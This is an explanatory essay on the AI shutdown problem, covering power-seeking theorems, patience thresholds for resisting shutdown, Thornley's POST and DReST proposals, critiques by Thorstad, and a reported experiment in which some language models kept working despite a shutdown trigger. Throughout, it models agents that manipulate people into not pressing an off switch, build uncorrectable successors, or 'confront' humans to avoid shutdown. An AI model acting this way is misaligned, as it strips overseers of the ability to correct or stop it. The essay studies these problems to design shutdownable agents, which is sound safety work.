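The sketch's main weakness is that it relies on people remaining in control but doesn't define what that means. The all-year agent shows how a simple definition can fail. Suppose people intend to shut the factory down halfway through the year, when it has made 50 tonnes. If the agent lets them and the switch keeps working, the plan is worth 50 + 60 + 120 = 230. If the agent talks them out of it, the switch still works all year and the plan is worth 280. The agent will therefore keep the switch working but manipulate people into not using it.

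One of Byrnes's critics made a more general version of this objection. People want an AI that would turn off if they chose to turn it off, even if they never make that choice. An agent that merely prefers histories in which pressing the switch and turning off go together can satisfy its preference by controlling whether anyone presses the switch. Byrnes answered that a ranking of histories could penalise manipulation and even take account of what the AI was trying to do. He also said the concept he had in mind involves causes and counterfactuals. This answers the objection in principle, but makes the concept harder to specify and to teach.

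A different worry is that a capable planner would look for plans that fool whatever part of it recognises the concept. Byrnes compares the agent to Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. If somebody offered her a machine that would make her falsely believe she had succeeded, she would refuse, because she judges plans by her own understanding of what saving the rainforest means, and this plan leaves it unprotected.

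But Sally's concept may still differ slightly from her colleague Ahmed's. They might agree about ordinary cases and disagree about strange ones, so that Sally sincerely does something that Ahmed thinks is terrible. An AI and its designers could differ in the same way, and a powerful AI would be able to bring about much stranger cases. Byrnes calls this an important open question. He suggests adding other concepts, such as "I'm being helpful", and detecting situations in which only some parts of a concept apply, but he doesn't claim to know how to make either work reliably.

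### Would the other preferences last?

Even if a designer gave it the right mixture, an agent might later become a pure consequentialist. *Foom & Doom 2* discusses three ways this could happen.

The first is that pure consequentialists would beat other AIs in competition. Byrnes expects one AI to become powerful enough to prevent any rival from appearing, and thinks it could do this without being a pure consequentialist. His reply depends on that forecast, because even a small disadvantage could matter if many AIs competed for a long time.

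Training could have a similar effect, because it selects for high reward and agents that pursue reward single-mindedly may get the most. Byrnes takes this more seriously, at least for reward functions that depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and its results. He thinks the human brain produces compassion with a different kind of reward function, so a solution probably exists, but nobody has found it yet.

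The remaining possibility is that when an agent reflects on what it wants, its preferences about the future might crowd out the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or exaggerated, although he is a bit uncertain. He objects to the assumption that an agent would follow its other preferences grudgingly while looking for loopholes, because a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all their intelligence to be one. He had also argued in 2021 that an agent wouldn't deliberately remove its own concern for human control, because it would judge that plan by its current preferences and give it a low score. He acknowledged that this doesn't rule out accidental changes to its preferences.

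In the discussion that followed in 2025, a critic replied that an agent could sincerely hold a preference without passing it on. An AI that objects to committing murder itself needn't build a successor with the same objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants this too. The critic compared the first AI to someone who is disgusted by insects but happy for somebody else to pick them up.

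In the factory example, the wording of the agent's preference greatly affects how it values a plan. Suppose the all-year agent cares only about people's ability to correct *it*. It could build a second system that nobody can correct, let that system make 150 tonnes, and keep its own switch working all year. The agent would value this plan at 150 + 60 + 120 = 330, more than any of the original plans. If it cared instead about people's control over the factory, it would value the same plan at only 150.

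Byrnes gave a similar answer. He suggested that an AI could want something to stay true of the world continuously, such as a particular person retaining power. This preference isn't about the AI itself, so the AI has a reason to build it into its successors. It also differs from wanting the person to have power eventually, which the AI might achieve by locking them up somewhere safe, taking power itself and handing it over later. The critic agreed that such preferences could be stable, but would still call them consequentialist. He also rejected Byrnes's claim that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AIs to care only about the distant future. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

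Another participant complained that Byrnes had never said how the agent would trade one preference against another. This matters because an agent that switched between two utility functions depending on the situation would have a reason, while using one, to rewrite itself so that it never switched to the other. Byrnes replied that one can combine all the preferences into a single utility function, as with the numbers for the all-year agent. But he agreed that he hadn't written one down for a real agent and might get stuck if he tried.

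### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Allowing preferences over complete histories makes it harder to predict what an agent will do. According to coherence arguments, an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, or it will do worse than it could by its own standards. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that this requirement excludes no behaviour if utility can depend on the whole history, so even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. Such a function can score each step by whether the agent does what a given policy prescribes, like the reward that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh described, except that the policy may now depend on the whole history.

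AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour. Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it lets the agent assign any utility to any outcome. If the agent can predict the results of its actions with certainty, the theorem requires little more than a ranking without cycles.

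Byrnes illustrates this with a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back. After 100 swaps she has spent a dollar and has the pizza she started with. If she cares only about which pizza she eats, she has wasted her money. But she may enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen. If each trip is worth five cents to her, she is four dollars better off. Nobody can tell from the swaps alone whether she is making a mistake.

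Some writers think Shah's conclusion is too strong. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments push agents towards goal-directedness, which she describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a push is compatible with Shah's twitching robots, since he showed only that they are possible.

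Coherence constrains behaviour if we limit what utility can depend on. If the customer's utility depends only on the pizza she ends up with and the money she has left, it is a mistake for her to pay for a series of trades that returns her to the pizza she started with. Requiring the utility function to be simple also constrains behaviour. For an arbitrary policy, Shah's construction needs a separate instruction for every possible history. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ histories after 100 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical agent could store a list of them all.

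Shah agrees that an agent which explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple, but he argues that it is an extra assumption that an agent works this way. Simple behaviour doesn't require a goal either, since an engineer could make the twitching robot by connecting a random number generator to its motors. This robot wouldn't protect its power supply, whereas an agent that planned to maximise its total number of twitches would, although the two might look the same for a while.

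An argument that advanced AI will seek power therefore has to explain why the AI would care about outcomes. One plausible reason is that people train it on outcomes. Reinforcement learning that scores later results will penalise an agent for spending resources only to end up where it started, even though an agent could in theory prefer histories in which it does this.

### Preferences over histories can increase power-seeking

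Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, found that whether caring about the whole history weakens an agent's reasons to seek power depends on what the history contains. His example is an agent that flips pixels in a webcam image for 50 steps and loses all influence over the image if it starts with the wrong pixel.

The same pattern appears in a smaller example. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to accept shutdown or stay on. At each of the next ten steps, it presses one of two buttons. If it stayed on, one button makes its camera show red and the other makes it show green. If it accepted shutdown, the buttons do nothing and the camera shows black.

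To compare the options, Turner takes any utility function and considers every way of shuffling its values among the possible outcomes. The table shows the share of these shuffled versions for which staying on is best, assuming no two outcomes have the same utility.

| What utility depends on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after staying on | Share that favours staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last observation | 1 | 2 | 67% |
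| All observations | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| All observations and actions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

An agent that cares about everything it observes has a stronger tendency to stay on than one that cares only about the last observation, because staying on lets it choose between 1,024 sequences of colours instead of two colours. If the agent also cares about which actions it takes, the tendency disappears, because there are then as many outcomes after shutdown as after staying on. Turner says the best behaviour for a typical utility function of this kind would look like random twitching.

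The 50% result depends on counting the agent's button presses after shutdown, even though they have no effect. If the history didn't record these presses, shutdown would again lead to only one outcome, and the share would return to 99.9%. Turner's argument also assumes that the agent acts optimally, the run has a fixed length and the environment is deterministic. The theorems that link power-seeking to patience concern state-based rewards, which are closer to the first row.

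The most important assumption is that every shuffled version counts equally. Designers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities, and one of Turner's readers argued that the goals people give to agents have enough structure to bring the tendency back. Designers can also use structure to prevent it. The all-year agent's utility depends on the history, but its designer chose the numbers so that leaving the switch alone would score highest. Turner's result is therefore compatible with Byrnes's proposal. Some preferences over histories make an agent leave its switch alone, but a designer who picked at random among the preferences that depend only on observations would almost certainly get an agent that resists shutdown.

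## How patience changes an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown

Turner's comparison of outcomes didn't cover patience, because his agents had a fixed number of steps and didn't discount. We can see the effect of patience in an agent that chooses between two actions. One sends it to an off state, where it stays forever. The other sends it to a hub for one step, and then it picks one of three other states and stays there forever. Each of the five states has a reward, which the agent gets at every step it spends there. We draw the five rewards independently from the same distribution.

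An agent with γ = 0 compares only the off state and the hub, so the off state is best half the time. As γ approaches 1, the single step in the hub stops mattering. The agent then compares four permanent states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so the off state is best a quarter of the time.

For γ between 0 and 1, the off state is best if its reward is higher than (1 − γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the best option's reward. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the hub's reward averages 1/2 and the best of three options averages 3/4, so the off state is best with probability 1/2 − γ/4. The table also shows a hub with 99 options.

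| γ | Off state is best, 3 options | Off state is best, 99 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Approaching 1 | 25% | 1% |

An agent's reason to avoid shutdown depends on both its patience and the options it would have later. Options that open up later are worth nothing to an agent with γ = 0, and patience makes no difference if the hub leads to only one option.

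### What the power-seeking theorems count

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalise this kind of example. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\* is the value of acting optimally from s and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent can't influence the reward of the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the hub has a power of 3/4, whatever γ is. In other environments power depends on γ. Suppose the agent can stay in a state forever, or alternate between it and a second state where it can't remain. The power of the first state falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because a patient agent cares that it can visit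 the second state only every other step.

Their first theorem is that if one state offers a copy of another's options, meaning the same patterns of visits after relabelling some states, then it has at least as much power as the other for most reward functions. Their second theorem is that if one action leads to a copy of everything another leads to, and the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

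"Most" again refers to a count of shuffles. Here, each shuffle takes a distribution over reward functions and changes which state gets which reward. For any starting distribution, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The theorems don't require rewards to be independent or uniform, and they hold for every discount factor γ below 1.

But γ can determine whether the theorems apply to shutdown. In the opening example, the agent can't stay in the hub, so no relabelling turns a route through the hub into staying in one state forever. The second theorem therefore doesn't cover this choice, and its conclusion can fail. If the five rewards are 0, −1, −2.5, −6 and −13 and γ is 0.5, the off state is best in 55% of the shuffles. If the agent could stay in the hub forever, the theorem would apply at every γ. With uniform rewards, the chance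 that the off state is best would then be 1/2 − 0.3γ.

Turner and colleagues have a separate result for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. These agents tend to head for larger sets of permanent states, so they would tend to avoid shutdown if it led to a single off state and staying on let them reach three others. They base their warning about shutdown on this result, but only conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

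Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that designers can redirect towards different goals. He concludes that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more cautious. It stresses that the theorem concerns most reward functions, not all, and leaves open whether today's leading AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It also notes Turner's own argument that trained agents don't optimise their reward.

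### Goals that fit the training

In practice, designers train an agent and hope that it learns the right goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether trained agents still tend to avoid shutdown. They assume that the agent learns a reward function that makes its behaviour in training optimal, though not necessarily the one its designers used. For example, if the coin in a video game is always at the end of the level during training, the agent may learn to want the coin or to want to reach the end. Both goals fit the training equally well, but they lead to different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else.

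Suppose the agent can shut down or carry on in a situation that never came up in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so a goal fits the training just as well if we swap them. Krakovna and Kramar take a goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward of the off state with that of a "recurrent" state, one that the agent can reach and keep returning to. In their model, the off state gives its reward only once. Let N be the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted. If N is greater than 1, the new goal favours carrying on. With n such recurrent states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals with a strict preference avoid shutdown.

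The discount factor enters through N:

- If the agent can reach the state at the next step and stay there, N is 1/(1 − γ), which is greater than 1 for any γ above 0.
- In the opening example, the agent reaches an option one step later, so N is γ/(1 − γ) and γ must be above 0.5. At least three quarters of the goals then avoid shutdown.
- If the state is 11 steps away, γ must be above about 0.835, and if it is 101 steps away, γ must be above about 0.967.

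A more patient agent therefore has more states that can outweigh shutdown. But how often shutdown is best also depends heavily on how one models the off state. With rewards drawn uniformly and γ = 0.9, the off state in the opening example is best in 27.5% of draws if it gives reward at every step, but in only about 1 in 15,000 if it gives reward once.

Krakovna and Kramar say that their result relies on simplifying assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal that fits the training must be equally likely. There must be finitely many states and actions, and rewards can't be negative. The discount factor must be high enough, and the agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The result depends most on the assumption that the goals are equally likely, which is also the one critics attack.

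### Paying to stay on

Patience matters even if we know exactly what an agent wants. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, which would give it nothing from then on. It can prevent this by paying a cost of c now, and it will then get a reward of r at every later step. Preventing shutdown is worthwhile if

γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ) > c,

which means that γ must be greater than c/(c + r). With c = 9 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.9. It rises to 0.99 if the cost is 99, and falls to 0.5 if the cost is 1.

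*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) derives a similar threshold for an agent that might never be switched off. The agent gets a reward of r per step, and at every step people shut it down permanently with probability p. It can instead "confront" them, which carries a penalty of C but removes the risk forever. Carrying on under human control is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and confronting them is worth −C + γr/(1 − γ). If C is zero, the agent confronts people when γ is greater than 1/(1 + √p).

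In this model, the agent also gives up its reward for the step in which it acts, so it loses C + r in total. With that adjustment, the threshold for certain shutdown matches the one above. The table uses r = 1.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Threshold if C = 0 (full cost 1) | Threshold if C = 8 (full cost 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.760 | 0.935 |
| 1% | 0.909 | 0.972 |
| 0.01% | 0.990 | 0.997 |

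Saklakov also calculates the most reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, it would give up nearly 49 steps' worth. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up fewer than four.

These figures depend on the generous assumptions that the agent always succeeds, that shutdown is worth exactly zero, and that the risk stays the same however the agent behaves. If a failed attempt leads to shutdown, an agent with γ = 0.99, a 1% risk and C = 1 needs at least a 52% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. At γ = 0.999 it needs only about 9%, and at γ = 0.9999 about 1%. Very patient agents are therefore willing to make attempts that will probably fail.

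Saklakov also cites Turner and colleagues to claim that an agent without a built-in aversion to confrontation will avoid shutdown for "almost all reward functions". This overstates their theorem, which establishes the result only for a majority of them. The threshold is sound, but it applies only to agents that get something from running that they can't get once they are off.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

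In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether one can design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that can influence the button, without relying on a particular reward function or on counting reward functions.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make someone more likely to. If the agent prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent the press, and if it prefers what would happen with the button pressed, it will try to cause the press. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers better chances of better outcomes, and that it predicts its own later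 choices. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

The second theorem concerns how often agents have such preferences. An agent could avoid them by being exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, but the offer of a slightly better job to do while running would then make it prefer the button to stay unpressed. Thornley concludes that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. An agent might also lack a preference between them without being indifferent, and Thornley bases his proposed solution on this possibility.

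The third theorem brings in patience. Suppose someone may press the button in ten steps, and the agent values staying on at that point at 10. By acting now, it can reduce the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, an expected gain of 4. It will pay up to 4γ¹⁰ for this:

- 0.004 if γ = 0.5
- 1.39 if γ = 0.9
- 3.62 if γ = 0.99

Thornley calls this a trade-off between patience and "shutdownability". Patience doesn't determine whether the agent wants the button pressed, and a patient agent that preferred to be off would give up just as much to get it pressed. A discount factor below 1 therefore limits how much an agent will give up to control the button, but doesn't remove its motive to do so.

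### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a count of shuffled reward functions is little evidence of what an agent will do, since an agent maximises the values it has and not shuffled versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her isn't lucky to have those values merely because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. The count would be informative if a slightly different upbringing could easily have produced any of the other possible preferences, but it couldn't. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI that has learned reasonably well from reasonably good examples.

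He also shows that the count depends on how we describe the off state. Suppose a designer replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the opening example, nine permanent sleeping states would be enough to make a very patient agent choose sleep 75% of the time. If the theorems predict behaviour, designers can therefore solve the problem easily by adding such states. But we can't predict an intelligent agent's behaviour by counting states if it would see that all the sleeping states are much the same.

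I think this dilemma means we can't use the count as a probability. It doesn't affect the patience threshold, which doesn't depend on the count and requires only that the agent gets more from running than from being off. An agent that wants to produce paperclips, and can't produce any while asleep, has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent may value power without being willing to disempower humanity for it. He is happy to be paid every month, but this doesn't mean he would rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, so an agent could seek power in order to save whales. The theorems establish at most that an agent has a reason to keep its options open. How much harm it would do to keep them open depends on what else it values.

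A second paper by Thorstad, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), applies a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar. Trained systems learn general concepts, such as theft, that carry over to cases they haven't seen. If every goal that fits the training were equally likely instead, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino one. Concepts don't always carry over correctly, as the agent that ignored the coin shows, but the objection is strong enough that nobody should read n/(n + 1) as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

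Direct evidence about resistance to shutdown is limited. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept working 88% to 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The experiment didn't vary how much the models cared about later steps, so we can't tell from it whether patience contributed to the resistance.

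### What a request to shut down tells the agent

Thorstad's main argument in the second paper is that the shutdown theorems don't account for whether anyone has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when asked. An agent's preference about being off may likewise depend on whether people have asked it to shut down.

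A shutdown request can change what the agent believes. Suppose an agent that cares about people expects to do 100 units of good by carrying on, but sees a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster worth −10,000 instead. Carrying on is worth about 99 and shutting down is worth 0. If worried people ask it to shut down, and it raises its estimate of the chance of disaster to 2%, carrying on is worth 98 − 200 = −102, so the agent wants to shut down. This is compatible with all of Thornley's conditions. A request can also change which histories the agent likes. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will dislike tampering with the button after a request, which violates the condition that tampering doesn't matter in itself. The all-year agent in the factory example was similar because it cared about what happened along the way.

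Patience can make such an agent more willing to shut down. Suppose the benefit of continuing to run comes immediately, but the disaster would come 50 steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent counts the expected disaster as a loss of only about 1, so it keeps running. With γ = 0.99, it counts the same expected disaster as a loss of about 121, so it shuts down.

The argument works only if the agent cares about the harm and believes that the people asking know something it doesn't. An agent that is sure they are mistaken will hardly change its estimate. Thornley also doubts that designers could train an aversion to tampering that was strong and general enough to rely on. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that anyone who expects the latter must argue for it separately.

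This reply works well for catastrophes, the only cases Thorstad sets out to discuss, but it is weaker for routine shutdowns. If a company wants to turn off a harmless agent because a newer one is cheaper, the request is not evidence of disaster. The agent may still comply out of respect for people's wishes, but only if that preference outweighs what it would gain by staying on.

### Impatience as a safeguard

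A designer might try to keep an agent's discount factor below the threshold for resisting shutdown. Heavy discounting can make an agent shut down, and Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, give conditions under which an agent will still shut down if its environment changes slightly. If all nearly optimal policies shut down within a certain number of steps on average, then policies that are close enough to optimal in a sufficiently similar environment take less than one step longer on average. The exception is an agent that can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles being off but which it can leave.

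Discounting can't easily discourage an agent from resisting shutdown without also discouraging useful long-term work, because both often require giving up reward now for more later. If an agent won't give up 9 units of reward now to disable its off switch and keep earning 1 per step, it also won't give up 9 to build a machine that earns 1 per step. No discount factor would lead it to build the machine but leave the switch alone. Or suppose a research project requires giving up 1 unit per step for 100 steps and then produces a result worth 1,000. An agent will start it only if its discount factor is above about 0.965. At that level, an agent that earns 1 per step while running would also give up about 27 to avoid being switched off.

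The safe level of γ also depends on how hard it is for the agent to resist shutdown. If disabling the switch loses the agent 9 units of reward, any γ below 0.9 is safe. If a more capable agent can do it for a loss of only 0.1, γ has to be below 0.09, which rules out almost any task that takes more than a step or two. A designer who sets γ by estimating this loss therefore has to judge the agent's capabilities correctly.

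Impatience doesn't prevent harm that is rewarded immediately. An agent with γ = 0 will cut the cable to its own off-switch if cutting cables gives the highest immediate reward. Impatience can even make such harm more likely, because the agent gives less weight to later penalties. Suppose an agent can gain 1 now by doing something harmful, and people will respond ten steps later with a penalty of 100. With γ = 0.99, the penalty counts for about 90, so the agent holds back. With γ = 0.5, it counts for less than 0.1, so the agent goes ahead.

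Impatience is most useful in an agent that has short tasks, can't gain quickly by causing harm, and has an off switch that is hard to disable. Even then, the designer has to make sure the agent's own goals discount the future as steeply as the discount factor used to train it, and training doesn't guarantee this.

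## An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Lowering γ makes an agent less willing to give up immediate reward to avoid shutdown, but also less willing to pursue projects whose rewards come late. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to separate these effects. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, which he calls POST (the T stands for "trajectories", his word for histories). A history's length is the number of steps before the agent receives a shutdown signal.

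Suppose an agent collects coins in runs that are either short or long. If it satisfies POST, it chooses like this:

| Options | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Short run with 3 coins, or short run with 1 coin | Always takes the 3 coins |
| Long run with 3 coins, or long run with 1 coin | Always takes the 3 coins |
| Short run with 1 coin, or long run with 1 coin | Chooses at random |
| Short run with 1 coin, or long run with 3 coins | Chooses at random |
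| Short run with 3 coins, or long run with 1 coin | Chooses at random |

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose each.

### Lacking a preference without being indifferent

Someone who is indifferent between a $10 note and two $5 notes will take the two notes if we add a cent. Any such improvement, or "sweetening", breaks indifference. Sweetening doesn't always break what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone with such a gap between pistachio and mint ice cream might choose between them at random, and still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

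The coin agent has a gap of this kind. It has no preference between a short run with 1 coin and a long run with 1 coin, and it still has none if the long run has 3 coins. No utility function can represent this, because the short run would need the same utility as both long runs, which differ in utility because the agent prefers 3 coins to 1. POST therefore drops completeness, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that an agent can compare any two options. Within each run length, the agent can still satisfy all four conditions. Thornley's earlier theorems about the shutdown button don't apply to the agent, because its preferences are incomplete.

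Most people's preferential gaps disappear if one option is made good or bad enough. Thornley would take the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint. The coin agent's gap between short and long runs never disappears, so it would choose at random even between a short run with one coin and a long run with a million.

### From random choices to ignoring shutdown

It might seem that such an agent would toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent never chooses between certain run lengths. Whatever it does, there is some chance that it will shut down early and some chance that it won't. If it gave a run length zero probability, Bayes' rule would never let it change its mind, whatever it saw. Its real choices are therefore between lotteries that give some probability to the same set of run lengths. Thornley's argument about these lotteries has four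 steps:

1. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same run lengths. This follows from POST and three further conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy.
2. If an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it won't pay to shift probability between them. For example, someone who has no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.
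3. Together, these imply "Neutrality". If one option is at least as good as another given every possible run length, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses it. It doesn't matter how the options affect the chance of each length.
4. Suppose the designer also fixes an exchange rate between utility in short runs and utility in long ones, and the agent's preferences satisfy transitivity and a weak form of independence. The agent then satisfies "Neutrality+", which means that it chooses the option X with the highest value of

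u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + u₃(X₃) + …,

where uₗ(Xₗ) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length if it chose X. Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out, so the agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

### One paperclip to avoid shutdown

In Thornley's main example, people want to shut down an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If the agent allows the shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 10% chance of running for a second step, in which it would make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of running for the second step and making 2.

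| | Total in a one-step run | Total in a two-step run | Chance of a second step | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the run lasts one step, and 3 rather than 2 if it lasts two. An ordinary agent that discounts the second step by a factor γ would allow shutdown only if γ were below 0.625. A neutral agent would allow it at any γ, because resisting loses a paperclip at the first step however long the run lasts.

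For the same reason, a neutral agent won't give anything up to be shut down sooner. An agent that preferred short runs might misbehave on purpose so that people would turn it off.

### Planning for the long run

A neutral agent can still invest. Suppose it can either add $1 to its user's bank account now, or invest and add $3 at the second step, with a 1% chance of shutdown before the second step in either case. Neutrality alone doesn't determine which it chooses, because taking the dollar is better if the agent runs for one step ($1 against $0) and investing is better if it runs for two ($3 against $1). Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up each option's totals for the two run lengths. Taking the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

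We can use the same numbers to follow Thornley's proof:

- Compare investing with a lottery that gives an even chance of a short run worth 0 and a long run worth 2.8. By Neutrality, the agent prefers to invest, because investing is as good in a short run and better in a long one.
- The exchange rate lets us move utility between the two halves of this lottery without making it better or worse for the agent. We can therefore make both runs worth 1.4.
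- By Neutrality, the agent prefers this new lottery to taking the dollar, which is worth 1 in either run. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

Giving both lengths equal weight can make the agent too hasty. If it could have $2 now, the sums would be 4 for taking it and 3 for investing, so it would take the $2 even though investing yields $2.97 on average. The designer can correct this by training the agent to weight short-run utility at 1% and long-run utility at 99%. These weights work like a fixed forecast of when shutdown will come. If the forecast risk of shutdown is the same at every step, the agent discounts geometrically, like the agent in the opening section that faces a constant risk. The difference is that nothing this agent does can change the forecast.

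POST can make the agent in the last section give up 9 units for a machine that earns 1 per step but not for disabling its off switch, which lowering γ couldn't do. Suppose a run may last 5 or 100 steps, and the two lengths have equal weight. Building the machine leaves the agent 5 units worse off if the run lasts 5 steps and 90 units better off if it lasts 100, so it builds the machine. Disabling the switch leaves it 9 units worse off at either length, so it doesn't disable the switch.

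### Training an agent to choose at random

An ordinary reward function won't teach an agent to choose at random, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, solve this by making rewards depend on earlier runs that the agent can't remember. They group runs in the same small grid of squares into series of 64. In the i-th run of a series, the reward for a coin of value c is

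λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. They set λ to 0.9.

With two lengths, the multiplier starts at 1. If the first ten runs are all long, the multiplier is 0.59 for another long run and 1.69 for a short one. The agent would benefit from alternating, but it can't tell which run it is in. Its best policy is therefore to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can within that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy does this. They call the scheme DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories".

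In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin in a short run is worth 2 and the best in a long run is worth 3. They score the agents on two measures:

- Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.
- Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, in bits. It is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

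| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST reward | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The agents with ordinary rewards almost always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, went for the right coin in either case, and learned about as quickly. Dividing by m requires the designer to know the most an agent could collect, which is unrealistic for complex tasks. When Thornley and colleagues left out the division, neutrality still stayed above 0.5 as long as neither length's coin was worth more than ten times the other's. A score above 0.5 means the agent chose the rarer length more than about 11% of the time.

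### The language-model follow-up

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extend this to neural networks. They trained agents in many gridworlds and tested them in new ones. The DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness and about 0.76 for neutrality. They scored 11% to 18% higher for usefulness than conventionally trained agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this gain, and suggest that choosing at random keeps agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

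*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on prompts with four options: the best and worst short runs and the best and worst long runs. It then tested them on a kind of choice that was not in the training. As in the paperclip example, a model could raise its expected score by making a longer run more likely, but doing so lowered its score at each run length. The table shows the results.

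| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

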